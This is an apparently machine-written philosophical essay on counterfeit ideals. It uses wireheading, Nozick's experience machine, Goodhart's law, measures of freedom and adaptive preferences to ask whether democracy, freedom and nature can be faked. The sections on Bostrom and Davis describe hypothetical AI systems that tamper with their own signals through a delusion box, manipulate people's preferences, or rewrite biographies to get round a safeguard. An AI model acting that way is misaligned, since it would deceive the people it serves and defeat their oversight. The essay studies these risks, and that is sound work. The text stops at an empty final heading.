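# Counterfeit ideals: whether democracy, freedom and nature can be wireheaded as happiness can

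## What wireheading is, and why other ideals raise the same question

Wireheading means producing the signal of success by acting on the signal itself, without achieving what it stands for. In the standard case, the signal is pleasure, and an electric current in the brain produces it. The word comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's stories from the late 1960s onwards describe addicts with wires in their pleasure centres and refer to real experiments on rats. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of artificial intelligence, illustrates the idea with a counter in an agent's head that registers how satisfied the agent is with its situation. Wireheading is reaching inside to turn the counter up.

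Most discussions of wireheading concern happiness, but people rely on signs to tell whether they have other things they value too, and those signs can be present when the thing itself is not. Citizens take elections as a sign that they live in a democracy, but an election can be held that decides nothing. People take the feeling that they could have chosen otherwise as a sign of freedom, but they can have that feeling when they had no other options. A walker takes a green hillside as a sign of nature, but a contractor can build one. These cases raise the question of whether democracy, freedom and nature can be wireheaded as happiness can, and whether tying such a value to facts in the world removes the danger or only moves it elsewhere.

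### The experiments on rats

James Olds, a psychologist with a new doctorate, came to McGill University in 1953 to work with Donald Hebb. He meant to study a region of the midbrain that controls sleep and waking. Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that one rat's electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds put the rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner, and it kept returning there. By the second day he could lead it to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours, put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms, and shocked its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point and stopped there, never going on to the food.

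Peter Milner, a graduate student in Hebb's laboratory, had taught Olds how to implant electrodes. In Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, rats delivered the current themselves by pressing a lever. According to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an account of the paper on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West, the lever worked for three hours and was off for half an hour, and the experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed it at least once. If a rat pressed more when the lever worked, they inferred that stimulation at that site was rewarding. When the electrodes were in the septal area, in the middle of the brain, they called the stimulation's control over the rat's behaviour "extreme", and possibly greater than that of any reward previously used in animal research.

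*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour at one site, compared with five or fewer for an unrewarded rat used to the box. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that were running for food after a day without it. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. AISafety.info repeats a stronger version, in which some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. The effect was less uniform than that version suggests. Of 76 electrodes that Olds and his colleagues placed more or less at random, 36 produced self-stimulation, 11 produced avoidance and the rest had no motivational effect. Some rats also became sated. One with an electrode in the forebrain pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour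 a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

Olds later wrote that many people had come to regard the stimulated regions as the brain's counterparts of the good things of life. For some sites, Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found evidence that the current works by activating neurons which, in a hungry animal, also respond to the sight or taste of food. At those sites, the wire produces part of the signal of food when there is no food. This doesn't establish whether the rat enjoys it, because the paper defines reward as something for which an animal will work, and an animal might work for something out of craving. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, an entry in an online reference work, raises the same doubt about people. It suggests that the kinds of wire writers have mostly had in mind might make a person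 want to continue without making her happy, though a better wire might do both. Philosophers have usually assumed the better wire, since the interesting question is what would be missing if the pleasure were real.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a person who floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and has whatever experiences he or she has chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years the person comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years' experiences from a large library. In the tank, it all seems to be really happening. Nozick asked whether anyone should plug in for life, and thought that on reflection we would not.

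Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging into the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and sometimes they want the experience only because they want to do the thing. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has long been in the tank is brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine confines its user to a world that people have made, and many wish to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what this one lacks, by transforming the user's character or producing results in the world. He found these machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. Richard Kraut (2024) also emphasizes that we would be passive inside the machine, only consuming experiences and cut off from the real world.

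Nozick returned to the subject in *The Examined Life* (1989), with a version that applies more easily to other ideals. He described a life full of satisfactions that all depend on deceptions. The critics who praise the person's work snicker behind his back, his partner has secret affairs, his children detest him, and he never finds out. This person wants others to love him, not just the pleasure of thinking that they do, and he takes that pleasure because he believes they love him. Nozick then imagined a tank that held everybody and gave each person a matching piece of one common illusion, and he still thought it objectionable. He wrote that shared perspectives may be one criterion of what is actual but do not guarantee it. This matters for political ideals because a whole population could believe that it governs itself and be mistaken, even if its agreement is easily taken as proof. Nozick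 also counted free choice among the things people want in fact, "not merely the appearance of that".

A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, can respond to the thought experiment by saying he would plug in. Nozick asked such readers to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse. The question is fair, but it is a weak argument because second thoughts sometimes correct first ones. It is safer to conclude only that anyone who would refuse for reasons beyond squeamishness about tanks and electrodes has at least one aim that no experience can fulfil.

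### Bostrom's list

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence, Nick Bostrom treated the problem as one of engineering. He imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible world a number, here in proportion to the happiness it contains. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. The definition must ultimately consist of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers, not other abstract words. Bostrom added in parentheses that similar issues would arise for a programmer interested in justice, freedom, glory, human rights, democracy, ecological balance or self-development.

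He is discussing how to write down a goal, a problem closely related to wireheading. A programmer who cannot define happiness will be tempted to substitute something measurable, such as smiles or a pattern of brain activity, and a capable machine may find the substitute easier to produce than happiness itself. The GreaterWrong entry extends the worry to love. An AI instructed to increase love could make people feel in love all the time, which is not what anyone means by calling love a virtue. Following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the entry explains that it is much easier to exploit the faculties people use to register value than to bring about what they value.

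*Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty. Davis argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good understanding of what people consider moral. Once it had that understanding, he could not see what would make it technically hard to get the machine to follow that morality. He seems right about understanding, since language models now discuss justice and democracy fluently although nobody has reduced either to memory addresses. The step from understanding a value to pursuing it is much less secure, since a forger also understands very well what makes a banknote genuine.

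### Indicators, referents and Goodhart's law

Diners want a restaurant's kitchen to be clean enough that nobody falls ill. This cleanliness is the *referent*, the thing in the world that the value is about. Diners cannot see bacteria, so they rely on the inspector's score by the door, the shine of the counters, or the owner's log of refrigerator temperatures. Each of these is an *indicator*, which is any feeling, measurement, record or verdict that people use to tell whether an ideal is realised. An owner who writes "4 °C" in the log every evening without opening the refrigerator is *tampering*, because he improves the indicator by interfering with the measurement, without changing the referent. Changing the definition or influencing the judge to the same end is also tampering.

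Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people start aiming at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. When little depends on the inspector's score, clean kitchens get high scores and dirty ones get low scores. If licences depend on it, owners will look for the easiest way to a high score, which may be to scrub the few surfaces that inspectors usually swab. An owner who does this has done some cleaning and falsified nothing, but the score has become a worse guide to how clean the kitchen is. Goodhart's law therefore covers more than tampering.

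### Counterfeits and literal satisfaction

Suppose the better wire exists and a person on it feels intense and lasting pleasure. The pleasure is real, and by a hedonist's standard she has everything. Someone who still finds her life a poor one must think that standard too low. This is *literal satisfaction*, a state that fully meets the stated definition of an ideal but lacks what people cared about in it.

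A rigged election is a different kind of failure. It has polling stations, ballot papers and a winner, but officials settled the result a week earlier. A democrat who learns of this concludes that there was no democracy, not that democracy was too modest an ideal. Such a situation is a *counterfeit*, meaning that it shows the signs of an ideal without realising it.

Full disclosure distinguishes the two cases. A hedonist who learns about the electrode can keep his verdict, because he never assumed that the pleasure had any particular source, but a democrat who learns about the officials has to abandon hers. The two failures therefore need different remedies. Inspectors, audits and better instruments can expose a counterfeit, but they don't help when a state literally satisfies the definition, because closer inspection only confirms that it does. Only an argument about the definition can help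 in that case.

An ideal can fall on either side, depending on how people define it. Nozick wrote that what we want is "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". For someone who means that by happiness, the wire produces a counterfeit, because the feeling isn't a response to anything. Democracy can move in the other direction. If a constitution defines it as regular elections with an honest count, a government that jails every serious rival but counts the votes honestly fully meets the definition. A ruler whose counterfeit has been exposed can also turn one failure into the other by having the definition rewritten so that the same arrangements count as the real thing.

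### Where tampering can enter

The owner has five ways to satisfy inspectors or diners without keeping the kitchen clean. He can act on the *measurement*, by inventing temperatures or holding the probe in iced water. Theorists of artificial agents study an extreme form of this, the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. He can act on the *definition*, by lobbying the council to raise the permitted temperature. He can act on the *judge*, by bribing the inspector or getting his cousin the job. Diners are judges too, and he can use lemon scent and bright lights to give them the *feeling* that the place is clean. Finally, in a town where every kitchen is filthy, diners may in time stop caring about clean ones, so the owner benefits from a change in their *wants* and has no complaints to answer.

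All five have equivalents in politics and in the care of nature, although not every ideal is equally exposed to each. Freedom seems most exposed where people judge it by how free they feel or by whether they get what they want. For democracy, the obvious weak points are the vote count, the definition of democracy and the observers. A river's health doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, but the public learns about it through instruments that somebody maintains and reports that somebody writes.

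Preventing a machine from tampering with one thing may lead it to tamper with another. Davis's proposal for a safe AI is a small example of this *displacement*. He suggested picking a set of admirable people and instructing the machine to do nothing that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. He added that the people should be dead, because Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate the preferences of living people. A member of the reading group noticed that the machine could still rewrite biographies, if those determine who the admirable people are. Another member thought both this and wireheading avoidable if the designer gives the machine a goal about the original referent rather than any proxy it observes, and saw no particular reason to think that impossible. That member did not explain how a machine that learns about the referent only through proxies could come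 to have such a goal.

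## Feeling free without real options

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke (1689) imagined that somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has long wanted to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke thought nobody would doubt that the man stays willingly, although he isn't free to leave. He concluded that liberty lies in the power to act or not to act as one chooses, rather than in willing or preferring.

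The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* point out that the man in Locke's locked room doesn't know he cannot leave, because he was asleep when he arrived. Everything he sees and feels is the same as it would be if the door were unlocked. Elsewhere in the *Essay*, Locke described a prisoner whose chains are off and whose door stands open, but who stays because the night is dark, the weather is bad or he has nowhere else to sleep. This prisoner is perfectly free, even though his reasons for staying are decisive. Both men prefer to stay and neither tries to leave, so they differ only in what would happen if they tried.

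Freedom is easy to counterfeit. The feeling of choosing comes from what a person does and wants, but his freedom also depends on the options he doesn't take. Because people rarely test options they don't want, someone could usually remove those options without making them feel less free.

### Interference and domination

Philosophers disagree about what freedom requires besides the feeling of it, and so about what counts as a counterfeit. In the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as the extent to which a person can act without others obstructing him. He later corrected this account, because if freedom meant only that nobody blocks what a person wants to do, a prisoner could gain it by learning to want nothing outside his cell. Berlin therefore counted all the options open to a person, including those he has no wish to take. On this account,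 Locke's man has a counterfeit of freedom. He sees no guard, hears no order and has no frustrated wish, but somebody has locked the door, and if he found out, he would agree that he had not been free to leave.

Philip Pettit thinks having options does not make a person free if somebody else can take them away at will. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considered a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. By Berlin's standard, the slave is free as long as the master leaves him alone. Pettit considers him unfree throughout, because everything he does depends on the master's permission and he has reason to keep the master happy. Freedom as non-domination requires that nobody has the power to interfere at will, even if nobody ever uses it. The kindly master's household therefore satisfies the ideal of non-interference but lacks what Pettit cares about.

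To counterfeit non-domination, the master would have to hide his power as well as refrain from using it. He could sign a deed of release and let the slave register it with a court whose judge takes the master's orders. The slave would have papers, a court and years without interference as evidence of his independence, but he would still be at the master's mercy.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply to Pettit that the master's power matters only so far as he might use it. The slave cannot insult him and count on being left in peace afterwards. That combination of actions is already closed to the slave, which counts as a loss of freedom even on an account based on interference. This seems right about most actual masters, but the two sides still disagree about whether a slave lacks any freedom if his master would certainly never interfere, whatever the slave did. To detect counterfeit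 freedom, Carter and Kramer need a forecast of the master's conduct, whereas Pettit needs to know who controls the court, and the slave's contentment is poor evidence of either.

### Counting options

Economists have mostly asked how wide a range of options a person has. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society had already ruled it out as unsuitable for women. In other versions, a village chieftain's pressure distorts her preferences, or an official makes the choice for her. Foster points out that such manipulation may change our view of the result even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway. An observer who knows only what job she has would miss the manipulation.

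Measuring the range of options requires a rule for comparing *opportunity sets*, the sets from which a person can pick one option. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for such a rule. Write A ≿ B for "A offers at least as much freedom as B", A ≻ B for "more freedom" and A ~ B for "the same freedom". In the form that Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, gives them, the conditions apply to any options x and y, any sets A and B, and any option z that is in neither set:

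- {x} ~ {y}. Two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- {x, y} ≻ {x}, if x and y are different. Having two options is better than having only one of them.
- A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change their order.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one reflexive and transitive ranking meets all three conditions. It ranks set A at least as high as set B exactly when A contains at least as many options.

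Comparing {train, bus, ferry} with {blue car, red car} shows what these seemingly harmless conditions imply. By the second condition {train, bus} ≻ {train}, and adding the ferry to both sides gives {train, bus, ferry} ≻ {train, ferry}. Since {train} ~ {blue car}, adding the ferry also gives {train, ferry} ~ {blue car, ferry}. Since {ferry} ~ {red car}, adding the blue car gives {blue car, ferry} ~ {blue car, red car}. Therefore {train, bus, ferry} ≻ {blue car, red car}. The steps don't depend on what the options are, so they also prove that cars in three colours offer more freedom than a train and a ferry.

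Suppose the residents of a town can leave by train, bus or hired car. The council closes the railway and the bus line, and gets the hire firm to stock its one model in ten colours. The number of options rises from three to ten, but anyone who can't drive can no longer leave.

Pattanaik and Xu saw the difficulty and called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result and blamed the third condition, because it implies that adding a red car increases freedom as much when the existing option is a blue car as when it is a train. Foster blames the first condition. He shows that weaker versions of the other two still leave only rules that count options, perhaps up to a ceiling beyond which extra options add nothing. If the ceiling is one, all sets are equally free. Foster's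 diagnosis seems deeper, because treating all single options as alike already discards the information needed to distinguish a train from a car of another colour.

### Weighing quality and diversity

One repair judges a set of options by the best one in it, by the chooser's own preferences. Ten colours of car then add no freedom for a resident who wants the train. But by this rule, someone who has only her favourite option is as free as someone who has it and a hundred others. Foster notes that Jill, whose favourite job is civil engineering, would be equally free whether it was the only job open to her or one of many. Locke's locked room would offer as much freedom as an open one, since it contains what the man most wants. A ruler can game the rule by finding out what people want, supplying it and removing every other option, or by changing what they want.

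Foster also describes a more cautious rule that combines quality with number. One set of options ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The council can satisfy this rule too if it keeps the train for a resident who likes the train best, abolishes the bus and the car, and adds ten models of unicycle. The resident's best option is unchanged, and the number of options has gone up.

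Gustafsson (2019) argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that adding an option which any rational person must like less than the existing ones doesn't increase the intrinsic value of the freedom on offer, so the council's unicycles wouldn't increase it. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, use a related idea to rank sets of options. They call an option essential if removing it would reduce freedom, which on one interpretation means that somebody with reasonable preferences would like it best. To compare two sets, they pool the options and count how many of the essential ones each set contains.

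This excludes junk, but gives power to whoever decides which preferences are reasonable. It also ignores similarity, so if one reasonable person likes red cars best and another likes blue ones, both colours count. Worse, Puppe and Xu show that the ranking can be circular. Suppose three slow buses, a ferry and a bicycle are each somebody's favourite, and everyone who favours a bus would prefer a fast train, but nobody else would. The buses beat the ferry and bicycle by three to two. The ferry and bicycle beat the train by two to one. The train beats the buses by one to nil, because nobody would choose a bus if the train were running. A council could replace the train with the ferry and bicycle, replace those with the buses, and then bring back the train, and the ranking would count each change as an increase in freedom.

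Other repairs take into account how diverse the options are. Pattanaik and Xu themselves later proposed sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups, so that a red car and a blue car count once. Van Hees objects that this treats options as either similar or not, so a blue train and a red bus count as just as diverse as a blue train and a glass of red wine. The obvious way to game the rule is to influence the sorting, for instance by persuading the authorities that a saloon and an estate car are different kinds of transport.

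A measure of range avoids the sorting. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, rank sets by how dissimilar their two most dissimilar members are. They admit that in their example, walking and the train score as high as walking, cycling, driving and the train. Van Hees raises the same problem with range measures of free speech. A regime that permitted only the opinions at the two ends of the political scale would score as high as one that also permitted everything between them.

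Van Hees shows that several ways of crediting each new option by its distance from the existing ones lead to contradictions. For example, the options might be holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, with each new option credited by its distance from the nearest one already in the set. One week alone and four weeks alone offer the same freedom. If three weeks is added to each, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. Adding two weeks then contributes equally to both sets, since it is one week from its nearest neighbour in each, so {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But adding two weeks before three reverses the ranking, because {2, 4} then offers more freedom than {1, 2}, and adding three weeks contributes equally to both.

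A person who loses some options and gains none has not become freer, and this comparison is much harder to game. The council avoids it by adding colours while it takes away the railway, and most real changes also involve both gains and losses. Foster therefore calls a ranking based on such comparisons alone severely incomplete.

### Experiments on steered choice

Magicians use *forcing* to steer a spectator towards an outcome without her noticing. Psychologists have borrowed the technique to test how well people's sense of choosing matches the choice they had. In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), one of the researchers, a professional magician, approached people on campuses and streets in Vancouver. He flicked through a deck of cards in about half a second and asked them to choose one by eye. He showed one card for longer than the rest, and it was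 probably the only one they could see clearly. In 98% of the 105 trials analysed, the person named that card or, in a few cases, the other card of the same value and colour, which he had left out of the deck. Of these people, 91% said the choice had felt free. The magician asked 61 of them why they had chosen the card. About half had no reason, and ten gave explanations that the researchers judged inaccurate, most often that the card had a bright colour, which some said of a black card.

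Several participants mentioned feeling nervous or under pressure, so some may have told the magician what they thought he wanted to hear. But the rates stayed high when he acted relaxed or dressed casually, and when an assistant asked the questions. The illusion was weaker in the laboratory, where 43 students each watched 28 rapid series of cards on a computer. One card in each series stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. Only 66% of the students said they had felt free, and when told about the longer display, 60% said they had noticed it. In an earlier study, researchers in Buenos Aires and Alicante forced the card only about 45% of the time. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* reports that their participants nevertheless felt as free about forced choices as about their other choices. Different teams have therefore found that people can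 feel free when their choices are forced, although the success rate of the force varies widely.

Olson's participants could have named another card, and two did. Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, in *The Magician's Choice*, tested a trick that is closer to Locke's room, because nothing the participants did could change the result. The experimenter laid four cards face down on a cafeteria table at Goldsmiths, University of London, and asked each person to touch two. If the target card, the three of diamonds, was among them, she kept those two, and if not, she took them away. She then asked the person to touch one of the remaining two cards and again kept or removed it as needed, so that everyone ended up with the target.

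The researchers excluded four of the 101 participants because of errors in the procedure. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their freedom in touching the cards at 80 on average, and the effect of their choices on the final card at 53. The first rating was reasonable, since they could touch any card they liked, but the correct answer to the second was zero. Participants typically explained their moderate ratings by saying that there had been only four cards to begin with; they had not noticed that their choices made no difference to the outcome. Those who saw the experimenter keep the touched cards in one round and discard them in the other felt no less influential than the rest. In further experiments, the illusion persisted through two repetitions and also occurred with objects that people might already have had preferences about.

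In *choice blindness* experiments, a person makes a real choice between two items, but the experimenter secretly swaps them and hands over the rejected one as if it were the chosen one. According to Pailhès and colleagues' summary of this research, people often fail to notice the swap and then give reasons for a choice they never made. Researchers have found the effect in consumer choices and political preferences as well as in less consequential matters. Card tricks alone would be weak evidence about freedom in ordinary life, because few people care which card they get, and someone choosing a career has more reason to check which options are really open. The political cases make it harder to dismiss the illusion as a product of indifference.

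### Satisfaction with freedom across countries

The Gallup World Poll asks people whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The World Happiness Report includes freedom to make life choices among six variables that together account for more than three-quarters of the variation in average life evaluations across countries and years. The sense of freedom helps explain a country's place in the happiness ranking, but the ranking is based solely on how people rate their own lives, according to *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a release from the UN-backed Sustainable Development Solutions Network.

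By this measure, people have seldom felt freer. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) puts median satisfaction across 138 countries at 82% in 2025, up from 71% two decades earlier. Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, found a consistent global decline over the same period. The two measures are only loosely associated across countries. The Nordic countries score high on both. Greece has high freedom ratings, but only 48% of Greeks are satisfied with their freedom. In Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which have very low freedom ratings, satisfaction is above 90%. Since 2006, satisfaction has fallen by 16 percentage points in the United States and 15 in France.

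Gallup suggests that people in highly restricted countries may feel social or political pressure to say they are satisfied. Such pressure could inflate the high figures in Vietnam or Bahrain, but it can't explain why so many Greeks are dissatisfied, or why satisfaction has fallen in France, where people can complain to a pollster without much risk.

A difference in what is being measured explains more, because it applies at both ends. Gallup asks about personal, day-to-day freedom, while Freedom House assesses political rights and institutions. Satisfaction with freedom also correlates closely with how people feel about their household finances. A Greek who answers "dissatisfied" may mean that she can't afford the life she would choose. If freedom is the range of options a person has, she is reporting a real loss of it. Berlin would have counted poverty as a loss of liberty only where it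 resulted from arrangements made by other people.

The high figures may also be partly accurate. A resident of Vietnam or the Emirates may have a wide choice of work, home and partner while having no say over who governs. If so, her answer reflects real freedom, as long as nobody reads it as a judgment of civil liberties. The trend in the Balkans, the Caucasus and eastern and central Europe fits this reading. Median satisfaction across 29 countries in the region, including autocratic Russia and Kyrgyzstan as well as Estonia and Poland, rose from 49% in 2009 to 82% in 2025. Pettit would add that this private freedom is insecure if an official can withdraw it at will, and a question about satisfaction is a poor way to find that out. The question also cannot distinguish people who have many options from people who have stopped wanting the ones they lack.

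## Changing what people want so that they have it

Satisfaction depends on both what people want and what they have. A government can raise it by giving citizens what they lack, but it also rises if they stop wanting those things.

### The contented slave

In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Berlin gave up the account of freedom on which a person is free if none of his wishes are frustrated. On that account, a prisoner could become free by learning to want nothing outside his cell. A master could likewise free a slave who longs to leave a locked estate, either by unlocking the gate or by conditioning him until he no longer wished to go out. The conditioned slave has no frustrated wish, but the gate is still locked, and the master's power over him, which is what Pettit objects to, has grown.

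Some people change their own desires to fit what they have. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that a man who wants only what nobody can take from him is freer than his master. Berlin compared giving up desires in this way to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. He granted that learning to want only what one can get may make a person happier or more secure, but denied that it adds to his political freedom.

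The conditioned slave is free if freedom means having no frustrated wants, but if it means having options, his contentment is a counterfeit of freedom. Counting options a person doesn't want means that conditioning can't make someone free just by changing his wants, but it brings back the problem of the railway and the ten colours of car.

### The arithmetic of trimmed wants

Ana works on an estate and wants five things: her full wages, free Sundays, clean water, a school for her daughter and a vote on the village council. She has the wages and the Sundays. An official scores her satisfaction as the share of her wants that are met.

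| What happens | Wants met | Wants held | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| The landlord digs a well | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Instead of getting a well, Ana stops wanting the school and the vote | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| She also stops wanting clean water | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| The landlord then takes away her Sundays, and she stops wanting those too | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If Ana has *m* of the *n* things she wants, giving up *k* unmet wants raises her score from *m*/*n* to *m*/(*n* − *k*), as long as *m* is at least 1. By the end of the table her score has more than doubled, even though she has less than she started with.

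The official could count how many of Ana's wants are met instead of measuring the share that are met. Trimming her unmet wants would then leave her score at two, but the landlord could raise it by teaching her to want things she already has, such as the sight of his annual parade. The official could instead score Ana against her original list of wants, which would prevent both kinds of tampering. But if she later decided, for good reasons, that she would rather have land of her own than a vote, her score would not reflect the change.

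### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster named this kind of change after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. An *adaptive preference* is a want that a person forms because the alternatives are out of reach. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify an arrangement that produced it.

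The fox is also wrong about the grapes, which aren't sour. A fox who simply stopped wanting grapes would not make that mistake, and he is the harder case. Elster objects to how this fox's preference arose. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought adaptation happens without the person's awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. He contrasted it with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists have tried to do.

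Elster judged whether necessity had shaped a want by asking whether the person was free to do otherwise. If a monk wants to stay in his monastery and knows that he could leave, his wish to stay isn't an adjustment to being confined. Elster also considered what happens when circumstances change. A villager who prefers the country may move to a city and come to prefer city life. If her preference reverses as soon as she returns to the village, she probably prefers whatever is available. If she still prefers the city after trying both, her preference probably reflects what she learned from living in each.

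The test can show that a want wasn't shaped by a lack of options, but not that it was. A prisoner may have loved solitude long before he lost the freedom to leave his cell. Elster's distinction between adaptation and planning is also less secure than he needs it to be. *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) argues that people can compromise their autonomy by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression. A slave who studies Epictetus and works to lose his wish to leave is planning his character, but the result suits his master as well as adaptation would.

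A defender of Elster can reply that adaptation depends on ignorance of one's own motives and planning does not. The fox could hardly keep calling the grapes sour if he admitted that he did so only because he couldn't reach them, whereas the Stoic can state his reasons and keep his resolution. This shows that the Stoic has more control over his wants, but not that he has more options, so his contentment is no better evidence of freedom in Berlin's sense than the fox's.

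### Judging deprivation

Economists often measure welfare by happiness or by how fully people get what they want. In 1985, Amartya Sen objected that someone who is hungry, sick and without shelter can score well on both measures if she has learned to have "realistic" desires and to enjoy small mercies. He cited a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although Sen regarded widows as the more deprived group. He concluded that an assessment should look at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as eating adequately or taking part in community life.

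Martha Nussbaum described a change in the opposite direction in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. The official who scored Ana would have recorded the programme as a harm, at least until the water arrived, because it gave the women unmet wants. Nussbaum therefore proposed a list of central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone up to a threshold, whether or not people ask for them.

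### Who may overrule a stated want

Such a list gives its author a reason to discount what people say. If a woman tells a development worker that she is content with her life, the worker can treat her contentment as a symptom, and then nothing she says will count as evidence against the diagnosis. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected to this attitude in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), which discusses women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. The women complained that the veil was hot and restrictive, but they also valued the respect and standing it brought them. Narayan thought they were striking a bargain under constraint and knew what they were giving up.

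*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and realizes that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with money. Observers who see only that she arranges the marriage may conclude that she has absorbed the values that oppress her. But she may want her daughter both fed and unmarried, and know that she can't have both. In that case food would help her and counselling wouldn't. One way to find out is to see what she does when she can feed her daughter without the marriage. If she was making a trade-off, she will probably take that option at once, whereas she may turn it down if her wants have really changed.

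Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences but limits what outsiders may do with it. In her book, she argues that public institutions should respond to "inappropriately adaptive preferences" through *deliberative perfectionism*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. The approach is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what people need to flourish, and deliberative because institutions have to work out with the women themselves which preferences are harmful and what to do about them. Khader considers a preference a candidate for change if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. She does not assume that a woman who holds such a preference is incapable of running her own life. She also denies that every case fits Elster's account of an unconscious reaction,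 according to LibreTexts.

This answers much of Narayan's complaint, because outsiders who are suspicious now have to discuss the matter instead of deciding it themselves. They still have influence, since somebody has to say what flourishing requires and the agency in the discussion usually controls the money. Offering people the better conditions is a more reliable check than discussing them, because a woman who can refuse a school place without losing anything has some of the freedom to do otherwise that Elster's test requires.

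### Lowered expectations of justice and democracy

Suppose the courts in a district always find for the landlord. Tenants learn to expect nothing and stop suing, and the justice ministry reports that disputes have fallen. Someone who thinks justice means satisfying people's wants may have to accept that the district has become more just, but anyone who thinks it requires impartial judges will see a counterfeit. The counterfeit is hard to expose because the tenants, who are best placed to complain, have given up.

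In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that the most insidious use of power is to shape people's wants and perceptions so that they have no grievances. Elster doubted that rulers can usually do this at will, and noted that they may benefit from resignation they did not cause. If he is right, the fall in disputes is a poor measure of justice even where nobody has manipulated it, and sending observers to the trials would be more useful than looking for a culprit.

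Lower expectations can also make citizens content with their democracy. People who never expected their votes to matter won't be disappointed when they don't, just as people who grow up beside a polluted river may think it's normal. But lower expectations can't make an election competitive. If democracy means having certain procedures, lower expectations affect only how people judge those procedures and how ready they are to demand better ones.

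An ideal of democracy that asks governments to do what citizens want is easier to counterfeit this way. If 70% of voters oppose a new tax, the government can make policy match opinion by dropping the tax or by persuading voters to support it. Persuasion is ordinary democratic politics, so the change of mind isn't itself the fault. It matters whether opponents could make their case, and whether the government would have dropped the tax if voters had stayed opposed. If it would have gone ahead regardless, the voters agree with the policy but don't control it, like the man in Locke's locked room who happens to want to stay.

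### Machines that change their judges

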